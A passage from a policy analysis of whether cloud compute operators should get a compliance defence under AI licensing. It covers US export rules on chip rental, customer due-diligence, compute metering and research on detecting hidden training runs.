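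The most hopeful comparison is with pollution. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had achieved little because they could measure emissions at firms inside and outside the programme. Compute operators already meter their chips, so they have a similar physical quantity to report. Most of that data is currently private, so an outsider could not repeat the comparison for cloud companies.

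Even good data would cover few operators and, hopefully, few violations. In the earlier invented example, a real programme cuts the yearly chance of a violation from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If 15 operators had real programmes and 15 had none, ten years would produce about three violations in the group without programmes and fewer than one in the group with them. Even if the authorities detected every violation, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Regulators would have to judge programmes by something that happens more often, such as how operators respond to warnings or to investigators who pose as customers.

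## Rules that already bind compute operators

Compute operators have no AI licences to check yet. But the United States regulates who may use its advanced chips, and several of its rules depend on operators knowing their customers. These rules are export controls, intended to keep computing power away from China and other rivals. They do not license training for safety, so a British or Japanese company that wanted to train a dangerous model might need permission to obtain the chips but not to train the model.

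### Customer checks in the 2024 cloud proposal

The proposal closest to an AI licensing regime never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to American cloud companies that rent out servers on which customers run their own software. The bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, was mainly worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks and moved to new servers before investigators could identify them. The hackers sometimes rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of who they were.

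Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. This would have changed how they opened accounts. In an earlier consultation, companies had told the department that they collected no standard set of information before opening an account, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get round them.

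The duty to identify customers did not depend on what a provider knew. A provider without proper checks would have broken the rule even if all its customers were honest, just as a bank would by having no anti-money-laundering programme.

The proposal would also have required a provider to report to the department when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department would have set the technical conditions that defined such a model and updated them as the technology changed. Providers would have had to cut off foreign resellers that did not report such transactions.

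If the operator in the running example were American and its customer foreign, the folder of genuine papers would probably have satisfied the identification duty. For the reporting duty, the preamble's wording required the operator to know only that the transaction could allow the customer to train a model, not that the customer was training one. An operator that rents out 4,000 advanced chips for six weeks can hardly deny knowing that, whatever the customer declared in its signed statement. The department's technical conditions would have determined whether this customer's model was large enough to report.

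The provider could have filed a report and let the run continue. To block a customer, the department would have had to investigate and then order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a particular country. Under most licensing proposals, the operator would have to refuse unlicensed customers without waiting for an order.

No final rule appears to have followed. The duty to report AI training rested on President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify customers rests on an older order, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021. A future administration could therefore revive the customer checks more easily than the training reports.

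### The exemption for providers that deter abuse

Section 7.306 of the proposal offered some providers an exemption from the duty to run the prescribed identity checks. A provider would describe in writing its programme for deterring abuse of its services, and would be exempt if the Secretary of Commerce found that the programme followed security best practices. It could seek the exemption for its whole business, for one type of account or customer, or for a foreign reseller.

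A provider had to put the programme into practice. The draft section describes procedures for identifying the warning signs of abuse, detecting them in customers' accounts, responding to them, and keeping the list of signs up to date. Each provider would have designed these procedures around its own size and risks.

This is close to a compute safe harbor in several ways. A government department that knows the industry would have judged the programme before anything went wrong, so the provider would have known whether it qualified for the exemption. Ultra and Impregilo learned what prosecutors thought of their programmes only after an alleged offence. The exemption could also have covered resellers, who cause much of the difficulty in the running example.

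But the exemption would have released a provider only from the duty to check customers' identities. The proposal did not make providers liable for a customer's hacking or training as such, so the exemption had no such liability to remove. An exempt provider that knew of a reportable training run would still have had to report it.

In effect, the department was offering to let providers monitor for abuse instead of checking identity. This looks like a good exchange in the running example, where the customer's identity papers were genuine but useless and the usage data would have exposed the customer. It would suit a licensing regime less well, because an operator cannot check that a customer holds an AI licence without first establishing who the customer is. Legislators would probably want both identity checks and monitoring.

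The standard was also unfinished. Many companies had hoped that the department would publish best practices they could adopt to avoid the cost of the new rules, but when it issued the proposal, it was still asking for suggestions about what those practices should be. A provider would therefore have had to design and submit a programme without knowing what the department would accept. Some commenters opposed any exemption, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order.

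### Permission that depends on a good programme

A good compliance programme helps operators outside the United States obtain chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to many countries. Under the validated end user scheme, the US government approves a recipient in advance, and exporters can then supply it without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the scheme to data centres, with the stated aim of creating "trusted ecosystems" for the responsible use of advanced chips.

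CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, sets out the criteria in force in August 2026. The applicant needs a record of, or a credible plan for, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, complying with American export law and respecting human rights. The applicant, its parent companies and its subsidiaries must also have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence users. The November 2026 rule amended the part of the regulations that contains these criteria, so some of the wording may have changed.

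Accepting a plan in place of a record lets new operators into the scheme, but the regulator must later check whether they carried out the plan. An applicant's state of mind matters little at this stage, because the applicant has to satisfy the government that it qualifies, and an operator with weak security doesn't qualify even if its intentions are good.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach in its January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The exporter must certify that the receiving data centre will vet its own customers. The application must list the data centre's know-your-customer procedures and physical security measures, and state that the data centre will limit its cloud services, including training and running models, to prevent unauthorised access. It must also name the remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent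 company in, any of eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.

An application without these certifications faces a presumption of denial. An application with them is considered on its merits but may still be refused, because the exporter must also meet other conditions, including ones on supply to American customers and independent laboratory testing.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the exporter promises checks on customers that the data centre has to carry out. If the data centre stops checking a year later, the exporter's statement may still have been honest when it signed. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications, but the arrangement's effectiveness depends heavily on how often it does so after the chips arrive.

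### Why renting chips fell outside export law

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent access to them through the cloud. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Exporting meant sending a chip, software or controlled technology out of the country, and a customer who only sends work to a remote server receives none of these.

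The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of the gap in November 2023 by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, restated the requirement. The requirement stopped the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company from buying these chips without a licence, but not from renting them from a Malaysian operator.

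According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the May guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips if they otherwise complied with the export regulations. This applied only "until further notice", so an operator would have been unwise to rely on it for long-term plans.

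Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access to controlled technology within the export-control statute. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it does not appear to have become law. The administration acted anyway in November, using its existing powers over the movement of chips.

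### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout because an executive order required agencies to do so. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary AI chip such as the H100, and "super intelligence" here does not refer to the hypothetical systems that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to prevent.

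The rule is also unusual because, according to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened before in their experience. Companies therefore have less past practice than usual to help them predict how officials will read the rule.

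Under its main provision, the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The bureau considers licence applications case by case.

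An operator can need a licence even if it imports nothing. American export law also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, and a change in how someone uses a chip can count as a transfer. For example, an operator in Japan might buy chips to serve Japanese customers and two years later want to rent them to a Chinese company. If the rental exceeds the threshold, the operator needs a licence before the rental begins. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American content is not available.

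This legal basis also limits the rule to chips that cross a border or change use abroad, and the bureau describes its target as overseas data centres. An operator in Texas that rents chips to a Chinese company without moving them seems to fall outside the rule. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule considerably narrows the old position on cloud access but does not entirely reverse it.

Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. On the rule's wording, applying by then is not enough. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could be worse than a fine for a company that needs a new generation every year or two, but it would be a much weaker threat to an operator that planned to run its existing chips until they wore out.

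Morrison Foerster also says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may end up arguing about them with the government.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. To rely on the exception, an operator has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so a dishonest customer only has to say it is running a recommender system. The customer in the running example told a similar lie.

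Apart from this exception, the customer's purpose makes no difference. The operator in the example would have needed a licence if the customer's parent company had been Chinese, even if the customer had told the truth and only served an existing model. If the customer and its parent had both been Dutch, the customer could have trained its model without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

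Under the rule, exporters also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever they know or believe about the buyer. The government considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach China. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but according to Stan, the exemption is conditional on monthly reports.

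### Twelve million TPP in chips

The threshold for a "significant" supply of computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. The table lists the TPP of several chips, calculated the same way from their published speeds.

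| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

The 4,000 H100s in the running example come to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold unless the government raises it.

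TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, not how much work it does over time. A customer with 758 H100s stays just under the threshold. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would pass 10^24 operations in about 39 days, enough to break the law in the running example. In about five months they would perform 4 × 10^24, which is what Scher and colleagues estimate DeepSeek-R1 took to train. An operator can easily apply this kind of threshold before a rental begins, since it only has to count chips. But an AI licensing regime that limits total operations would also need to consider how long the customer keeps the chips.

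An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system, even if the links are purely digital. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they sell to customers from restricted countries separate from the rest.

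But sites that are not linked count separately. A customer could rent 700 H100s at each of three such sites and hold 2,100 chips, nearly three times the number that would cross the threshold in one place. Training one model across all three would be harder than using a single cluster, but the customer could still train a different model at each. Renting from three unconnected operators would have the same effect, and the operators would not necessarily know about each other. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider addressing the threshold and the method of adding up sites in public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

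### Knowledge and "robust due diligence"

The bureau's summary of the rule says that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying with the new control. This includes checking whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. The summary doesn't say that an operator will escape liability if it carries out these checks and is deceived, so operators should not treat them as a safe harbor.

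The checks can still protect an operator indirectly, because liability under section 744.24 depends on knowledge. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts.

Suppose a customer's papers list a Singapore holding company as its owner, and that company belongs to a group in Shanghai. An operator that searches the company registers, asks who owns the holding company and receives a convincing forgery probably lacks knowledge. An operator that sees the customer's engineers logging in from Shanghai every day and decides not to ask is in much more trouble. An operator that never noticed the logins because its compliance staff didn't look at them falls between the two. Because the government now expects robust checks,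 it can more easily argue that this operator was avoiding the facts.

Unlike a compliance defence, the knowledge test leaves the burden of proof with the government, and the operator can use the records of its checks as evidence that it did not know. An operator that checked carelessly can still win if it was sincerely ignorant. Careful checks do not protect an operator that found its customer had a Chinese parent company and rented out the chips anyway.

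The test also gives operators a reason to be wary of searching, much as Arlen feared that firms would avoid collecting evidence against themselves. A search that finds nothing helps the operator, but one that finds an ambiguous connection to China may require it to refuse the customer or wait for a licence. The broad definition of knowledge reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because deliberate avoidance is hard to prove unless someone wrote down the decision not to search.

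It is less clear whether poor diligence breaks the rule by itself. The bureau's summary describes the checks as required, which suggests that the bureau could penalise an operator even if all its customers were lawful. But the licence requirement, as Morrison Foerster describes it, depends on the operator's knowledge of a prohibited use, which suggests that the checks matter only as a way to comply with that requirement. The first reading is stricter and gives operators something like the bank programme duty, while the second gives them an ordinary knowledge test with a strong warning attached. Operators have good reason to ask for clarification in their comments, because the difference is large in practice.

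### How programmes count in export penalties

The government considers good procedures more explicitly when it sets a penalty. The bureau's guidelines for civil cases, in a supplement to part 766 of the export regulations, list the company's compliance programme among the factors to weigh. Officials consider whether the programme existed at the time of the violation, how well it matched the company's risks, and whether it uncovered the problem. A poor programme can count against a company. This is compliance credit, as in American criminal sentencing, but without the three-point formula, so a company can't calculate how much its programme would reduce the penalty.

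The value of reporting a violation is easier to estimate. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction, unless a fixed statutory sum is higher. If an exporter ships $20 million of chips in breach of the rules and officials consider the case egregious, the starting point for the penalty can be as high as $40 million. Voluntary reporting lowers that limit to $20 million. Officials then adjust the figure for the exporter's compliance programme and other factors. As with the Justice Department's enforcement policy, a good programme may therefore be worth most when it finds a violation early enough for the company to report it.

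Officials can also take into account that they would probably have granted a licence had the company applied. Under an AI licensing regime, a similar rule could distinguish an operator that hosted a harmless run whose developer had missed the paperwork from one that hosted a run no regulator would have approved. Criminal penalties, by contrast, require prosecutors to prove that the company broke the rules wilfully. An operator with a working programme is less likely to have done so, and its records may help to persuade a jury that it did not.

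## What procedures a compute operator could show

American export rules expect operators to check their customers carefully but mostly let operators decide how. An operator that had to prove its prevention programme in court would need something more definite. Many of the current ideas come from Egan and Heim, who adapted banks' customer checks to cloud computing in 2023, and from Heim and colleagues, who worked out in 2024 how much operators could learn about what their customers do.

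### Eight controls and the records behind them

The table adapts the usual parts of a prevention programme, such as Britain's six principles, to renting out chips. The last column lists evidence that a control had some effect.

| Control | What the operator does | Record that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Ranks customers by cluster size, length of rental and how much it knows about them | Rankings dated before each rental, with the extra checks that followed a high one |
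| Ownership checks | Identifies the customer's directors and real owners and checks them against public registers | The operator's own searches, the discrepancies it found and the customers it refused |
| Licence verification | Confirms the AI licence with the regulator before giving access | The regulator's reply, timed before the customer's first login |
| Metering | Adds up the operations each customer could have performed | Daily totals that match the bills, and alerts sent as customers neared their limits |
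| Workload classification | Compares the chips' activity with the customer's declared use | Error rates on test jobs of a known type, and the follow-up to each mismatch |
| Reseller terms | Makes resellers identify their customers and accept metering, audits and suspension | Audits of resellers' files, and the contracts it corrected or ended as a result |
| Escalation | Sends warnings to someone outside the sales team who can act on them | The time from each warning to a decision, and the reasons for the decision |
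| Suspension | Pauses or cuts off a customer's access | The time from each decision to the shutdown, including in drills |

Egan and Heim propose that operators identify anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If a customer subleases its chips, operators would also investigate the sublessors. Warning signs would include unclear funding and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

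In the running example, the ownership checks found nothing wrong, and the operator never asked for a licence because the customer had declared a use that didn't need one. A better procedure would base the licence check on the capacity of the rented chips. Anyone renting enough of them to exceed the legal limit would have to show a licence or let the operator check that it was not training a model. The operator would confirm any licence directly with the regulator, since a customer that lies about its purpose may also forge a certificate.

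Escalation matters because a warning is useless if nobody acts on it, as apparently happened with Ultra's Algerian agent. An operator's log should therefore record how each warning was handled, including the decision reached. A log full of warnings that nobody followed up would damage the defence, and an empty log would suggest that nobody had been looking for problems.

Suspension is technically easy but can be expensive. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the six-week rental in the running example was worth about $10 million, and stopping it after a week would have cost the operator $8.4 million. Whoever decides whether to suspend a customer should therefore not earn commission on the rental, and the contract should make a customer that breaks the rules pay for the time it loses. Heim and colleagues describe milder options, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips.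 They also want customers to be able to appeal, which would limit the damage when the operator is wrong.

### What an operator sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six of them. They found that operators already hold several kinds of information, which differ in how easily a customer can falsify them:

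- **Customer details**, such as names, payment cards and internet addresses. Customers can fake much of this.
- **Billing data**, such as the type of chips and the hours of use. Customers would find this very hard or impossible to alter.
- **Cluster data**, such as power consumption and traffic between machines. Operators collect this for maintenance. A customer could change the readings by changing how its job runs, but the job would probably run more slowly.
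- **Chip data**, such as how busy each processor and its memory are. Only some operators collect this, and customers can influence it in the same way.

Operators generally can't keep or inspect a customer's code, training data or settings, so they can't tell, for example, what a model is learning or whether its developer ran a safety test.

Legislators usually start with customer checks that rely on the information that is easiest to fake. A court assessing an operator's programme should give more weight to what the operator did with its billing and cluster data.

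Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. The customer in the running example claimed to be serving a model to paying users, who would have been sending it requests all day. If the customer's chips had exchanged almost no data with the internet, the operator could have noticed this without reading any of the customer's files.

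### Metering a training run

Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so an operator can estimate a customer's total operations from its invoices. At the running example's 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

On 30,000 chips, that is about 2,315 hours, or 96 days. The next table applies the same calculation to lower thresholds.

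| Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 30,000 chips | Time on 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | 96 days | 2 years |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 10 days | 72 days |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 23 hours | 7 days |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 14 minutes | 1.7 hours |

The operator in the running example could have worked out from the order form, before anyone switched on a chip, that its customer would be able to exceed the legal limit.

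Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate a theoretical compute budget, because it measures how much computation the customer could have done. An empirical budget uses readings from the hardware, such as how busy the chips were. The theoretical figure is an upper limit if the operator assumes the chips ran at full speed. A run of 10^26 operations would then take only 28 million chip-hours, so a customer that has bought fewer can't have reached the threshold.

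Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would reduce the minimum to 14 million chip-hours, because an H100 works about twice as fast with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have already trained large models in 8-bit formats. A cautious operator would therefore begin closer checks at about a fifth of the 69 million chip-hours that a typical run needs.

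Newer chips also need fewer hours for the same run. On Nvidia's B200, a run of 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 31 million chip-hours. A limit written in chip-hours would soon be out of date, so the operator should record the type of chip and convert to operations. Operators covered by the November 2026 rule already have to calculate their chips' speed for its TPP threshold, so the only other figure they need is the time.

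### Frontier models below the threshold

Policymakers have often used the figure of 10^26 operations, from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, to identify the most advanced models, but it no longer does this reliably. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than this to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

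An operator that metered every customer perfectly against a limit of 10^26 FLOPs would have correctly let most of these models through, because their developers would not have needed a licence. The fault would lie with the legal threshold. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June.

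Lowering the compute threshold subjects more customers to checks. Egan and Heim wanted to start at about the level of GPT-4, so that the checks would fall on only a few customers and well-resourced operators. A customer with 10,000 chips reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval from 10^22 FLOP, which ten chips reach in the same time. At that level, operators would have to ask ordinary businesses and university departments for licences.

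Operators that record each customer's actual compute totals, instead of just noting "below threshold", can quickly identify which current customers are affected if the legislature lowers the threshold.

Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies use it to set common limits on development. Pretraining loss may track a model's ability more closely than compute does, but an operator can't see it without access to the customer's results. An operator can therefore check less by itself as a licensing regime relies more on such measures.

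### How accurately operators can recognise training

A meter shows how much compute a customer used but not what for. To check a declared use, the operator needs workload classification, which means inferring the type of job from how the chips behave.

Heim and colleagues cited earlier research in which software distinguished between kinds of AI job with 95 per cent accuracy. They warned that real customers' jobs would vary more than the test jobs, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if every error meant reporting a lawful customer to the government.

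Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could detect training from routine chip readings. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, including training, model serving and unrelated work such as video rendering. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals a customer's code or data. The software identified whether a job was training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, catching 98.9 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of the others.

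A 3 per cent error rate still produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 customers say they only serve models, and two of them are secretly training. If the study's rates applied to whole rentals, the operator would probably catch both but also flag about 30 honest customers, so only one warning in 16 would be right. Suspending flagged customers automatically would therefore be a mistake. The operator could instead discard warnings about customers whose total usage is too small to matter, then ask the remaining flagged customers for an explanation.

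The software did worse against deliberate disguise. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases, which were of a kind it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari also used at most eight chips at a time, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a run across thousands. A large run might be easier to recognise because its chips work in step, but this has not been tested.

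The operator can also adjust how sensitive the software is. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a setting that misses very little and a cloud company to prefer one that rarely bothers its customers. An operator relying on a compliance defence should record the setting, who chose it and how many test jobs the software missed with it, because otherwise the operator could buy good software and reduce the sensitivity until it found nothing.

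### When a run uses several operators

An operator can meter only its own chips. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among five operators, each sees 2 × 10^25, and none can work out the total from its own records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises regulators to assume that a cloud company's apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor.

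An operator can find linked customers within its own business by comparing their owners, payment details and contacts. Egan and Heim think cloud companies probably do this already to stop people from getting round their terms of service. Comparing customers with a competitor's is harder, because American antitrust law may restrict what the two companies can share. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this.

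Heim and colleagues suggest that operators estimate how fast a customer could compute, as well as how much computation it uses in total. A customer that uses 30,000 chips for 20 days would not reach 10^26 operations, but at that rate it would in 96 days. A regulator that received these estimates from every operator could add them up. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Seferis and Fist concluded in 2025 that regulators could detect training runs divided among operators, but only if each operator can reliably classify the work on its own chips.

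Licences raise a similar problem. A developer licensed for 10^25 operations could show the same licence to three operators and use the full amount at each, and every operator would have a valid confirmation on file. To prevent this, the regulator would have to record how much of each licence the developer had already used. An operator can't fairly lose its defence because it couldn't see a competitor's meters, but it could lose it for not reporting its own totals to the regulator.

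### Privacy and constitutional objections

Metering doesn't require anyone to read code or data, but it can reveal when customers are training a large model, which they may not want a rival or a government to know. Detailed readings can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. An operator should therefore take readings once a second rather than millions of times a second, if the coarser readings are good enough.

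Heim and colleagues suggest that operators keep most of these records to themselves and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also hope customers will be able to use secure areas built into chips to prove particular facts about a job without revealing the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes placing the meters in such an area to make the readings harder to falsify. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

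Reporting across borders is more contentious. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that operators report customers in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information. The arrangement would work only between governments that trust each other.

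In the United States, the main constitutional objection would rest on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't apply to a private company that reads its own meters to prepare bills. But if the law makes the company monitor customers for the authorities, a court may treat it as the government's agent. A compliance defence leaves monitoring formally voluntary, although an operator facing a $2 billion fine would have little choice.

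Past decisions suggest that a metering requirement would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no protected privacy interest in their bank's records. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), it refused to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location because they reveal so much about a person's life, but records of a company's chip-hours reveal far less. A duty to inspect code or training data would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

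Operators could object on their own behalf too. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before complying. A law giving officials immediate access to operators' customer files would be open to the same challenge. Some developers might also object to licensing itself, arguing that code is speech and that the government can't require permission to produce it.

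### Operators that train their own models

When the operator is also the developer, ownership checks and reseller terms are irrelevant, and the company has a reason to falsify its own meter readings. Heim and colleagues see a similar danger when the operator and developer have close financial ties, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest closer outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the operators themselves.

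Such a company could still keep useful records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every job. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. Even that error may be too large for a licensing regime. If it meant 6 per cent of computing power, a company with 100,000 chips could have 6,000 unaccounted for, enough to complete a run of 10^25 operations in 48 days.

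Anthropic published some figures on how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Letting outsiders compare the published figures with the underlying logs is a much better check than publishing the figures alone, but it still depends on the logs being genuine.

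Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator controls the software that reports its chips' readings, so it could invent the readings or replay old ones. So they clamped an outside sensor around a chip's power cable, and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor but first recorded what permitted work looked like on the chip, then flagged anything different. This caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work.

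Both studies used a single chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 4,000 chips would send inspectors about 11,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, but they would still have to fit and protect a sensor on every chip they wanted to watch.

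A meter on the whole building's power supply would be much simpler. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. In small tests, the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. However, the paper used simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. The readings also don't show whether a run has a licence, so inspectors would still need to compare them with the company's log.

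## Whether the defence suits compute operators

Compute operators can keep better records of prevention than most companies accused of bribery, because they already meter their chips. It doesn't follow that the law should excuse an operator with good records when a customer trains an unlicensed model anyway. The case for excusing it rests on five premises:

1. Operators can prevent a useful share of unlicensed training.
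2. Without a defence, they would monitor too little or refuse lawful customers.
3. A court or agency can tell a real programme from a paper one.
4. Enough cases will arise for the standard to become clear.
5. The violations that slip past a good programme are tolerable.

Nobody appears to have published this argument for compute operators. Researchers have defended the first premise, and trade associations have asserted parts of the second. The other three premises, and most of the objections to them, are inferences from how compliance defences have fared in bribery, employment and banking law.

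### Who has asked for a safe harbor

Researchers on compute governance have mostly proposed duties for operators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, suggests that operators could report how much compute developers use and refuse to serve unlicensed firms. Egan and Heim come closer to the question of fault by proposing that regulators impose "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance" and also coach operators. An operator that tried honestly to comply and failed would presumably be coached, which would give it some of the benefit of a defence but no right to one.

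Industry groups asked for safe harbors in response to the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer checks. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that a company would not learn whether the department accepted its judgements about risk until it was too late to change them. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, welcomed the exemption for providers that deter abuse, but wanted companies to qualify by meeting published standards instead of applying. CCIA (2024), another technology trade association, found "serious defects" in the exemption process, and CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) asked the government to emphasise a stronger version of the exemption over customer identification. These requests all concerned a duty to identify customers. None sought protection from liability for what a customer trained, because the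 proposal did not impose that liability.

Writers on AI liability have focused on developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims when users misuse their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that the government's cybersecurity strategy recommended safe harbors in connection with new liability rules. Legislators could adapt any of these ideas to operators, but a developer can test its own model, whereas an operator mostly knows only how heavily its chips are used.

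### How much unlicensed training operators could stop

Developers rent enough compute for operators' refusals to matter. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that Chinese users' reported remote access could increase the compute available to China by at least 60 per cent in 2026. Those users are avoiding export controls rather than AI licensing requirements, but a developer without a licence would presumably try the same rental market.

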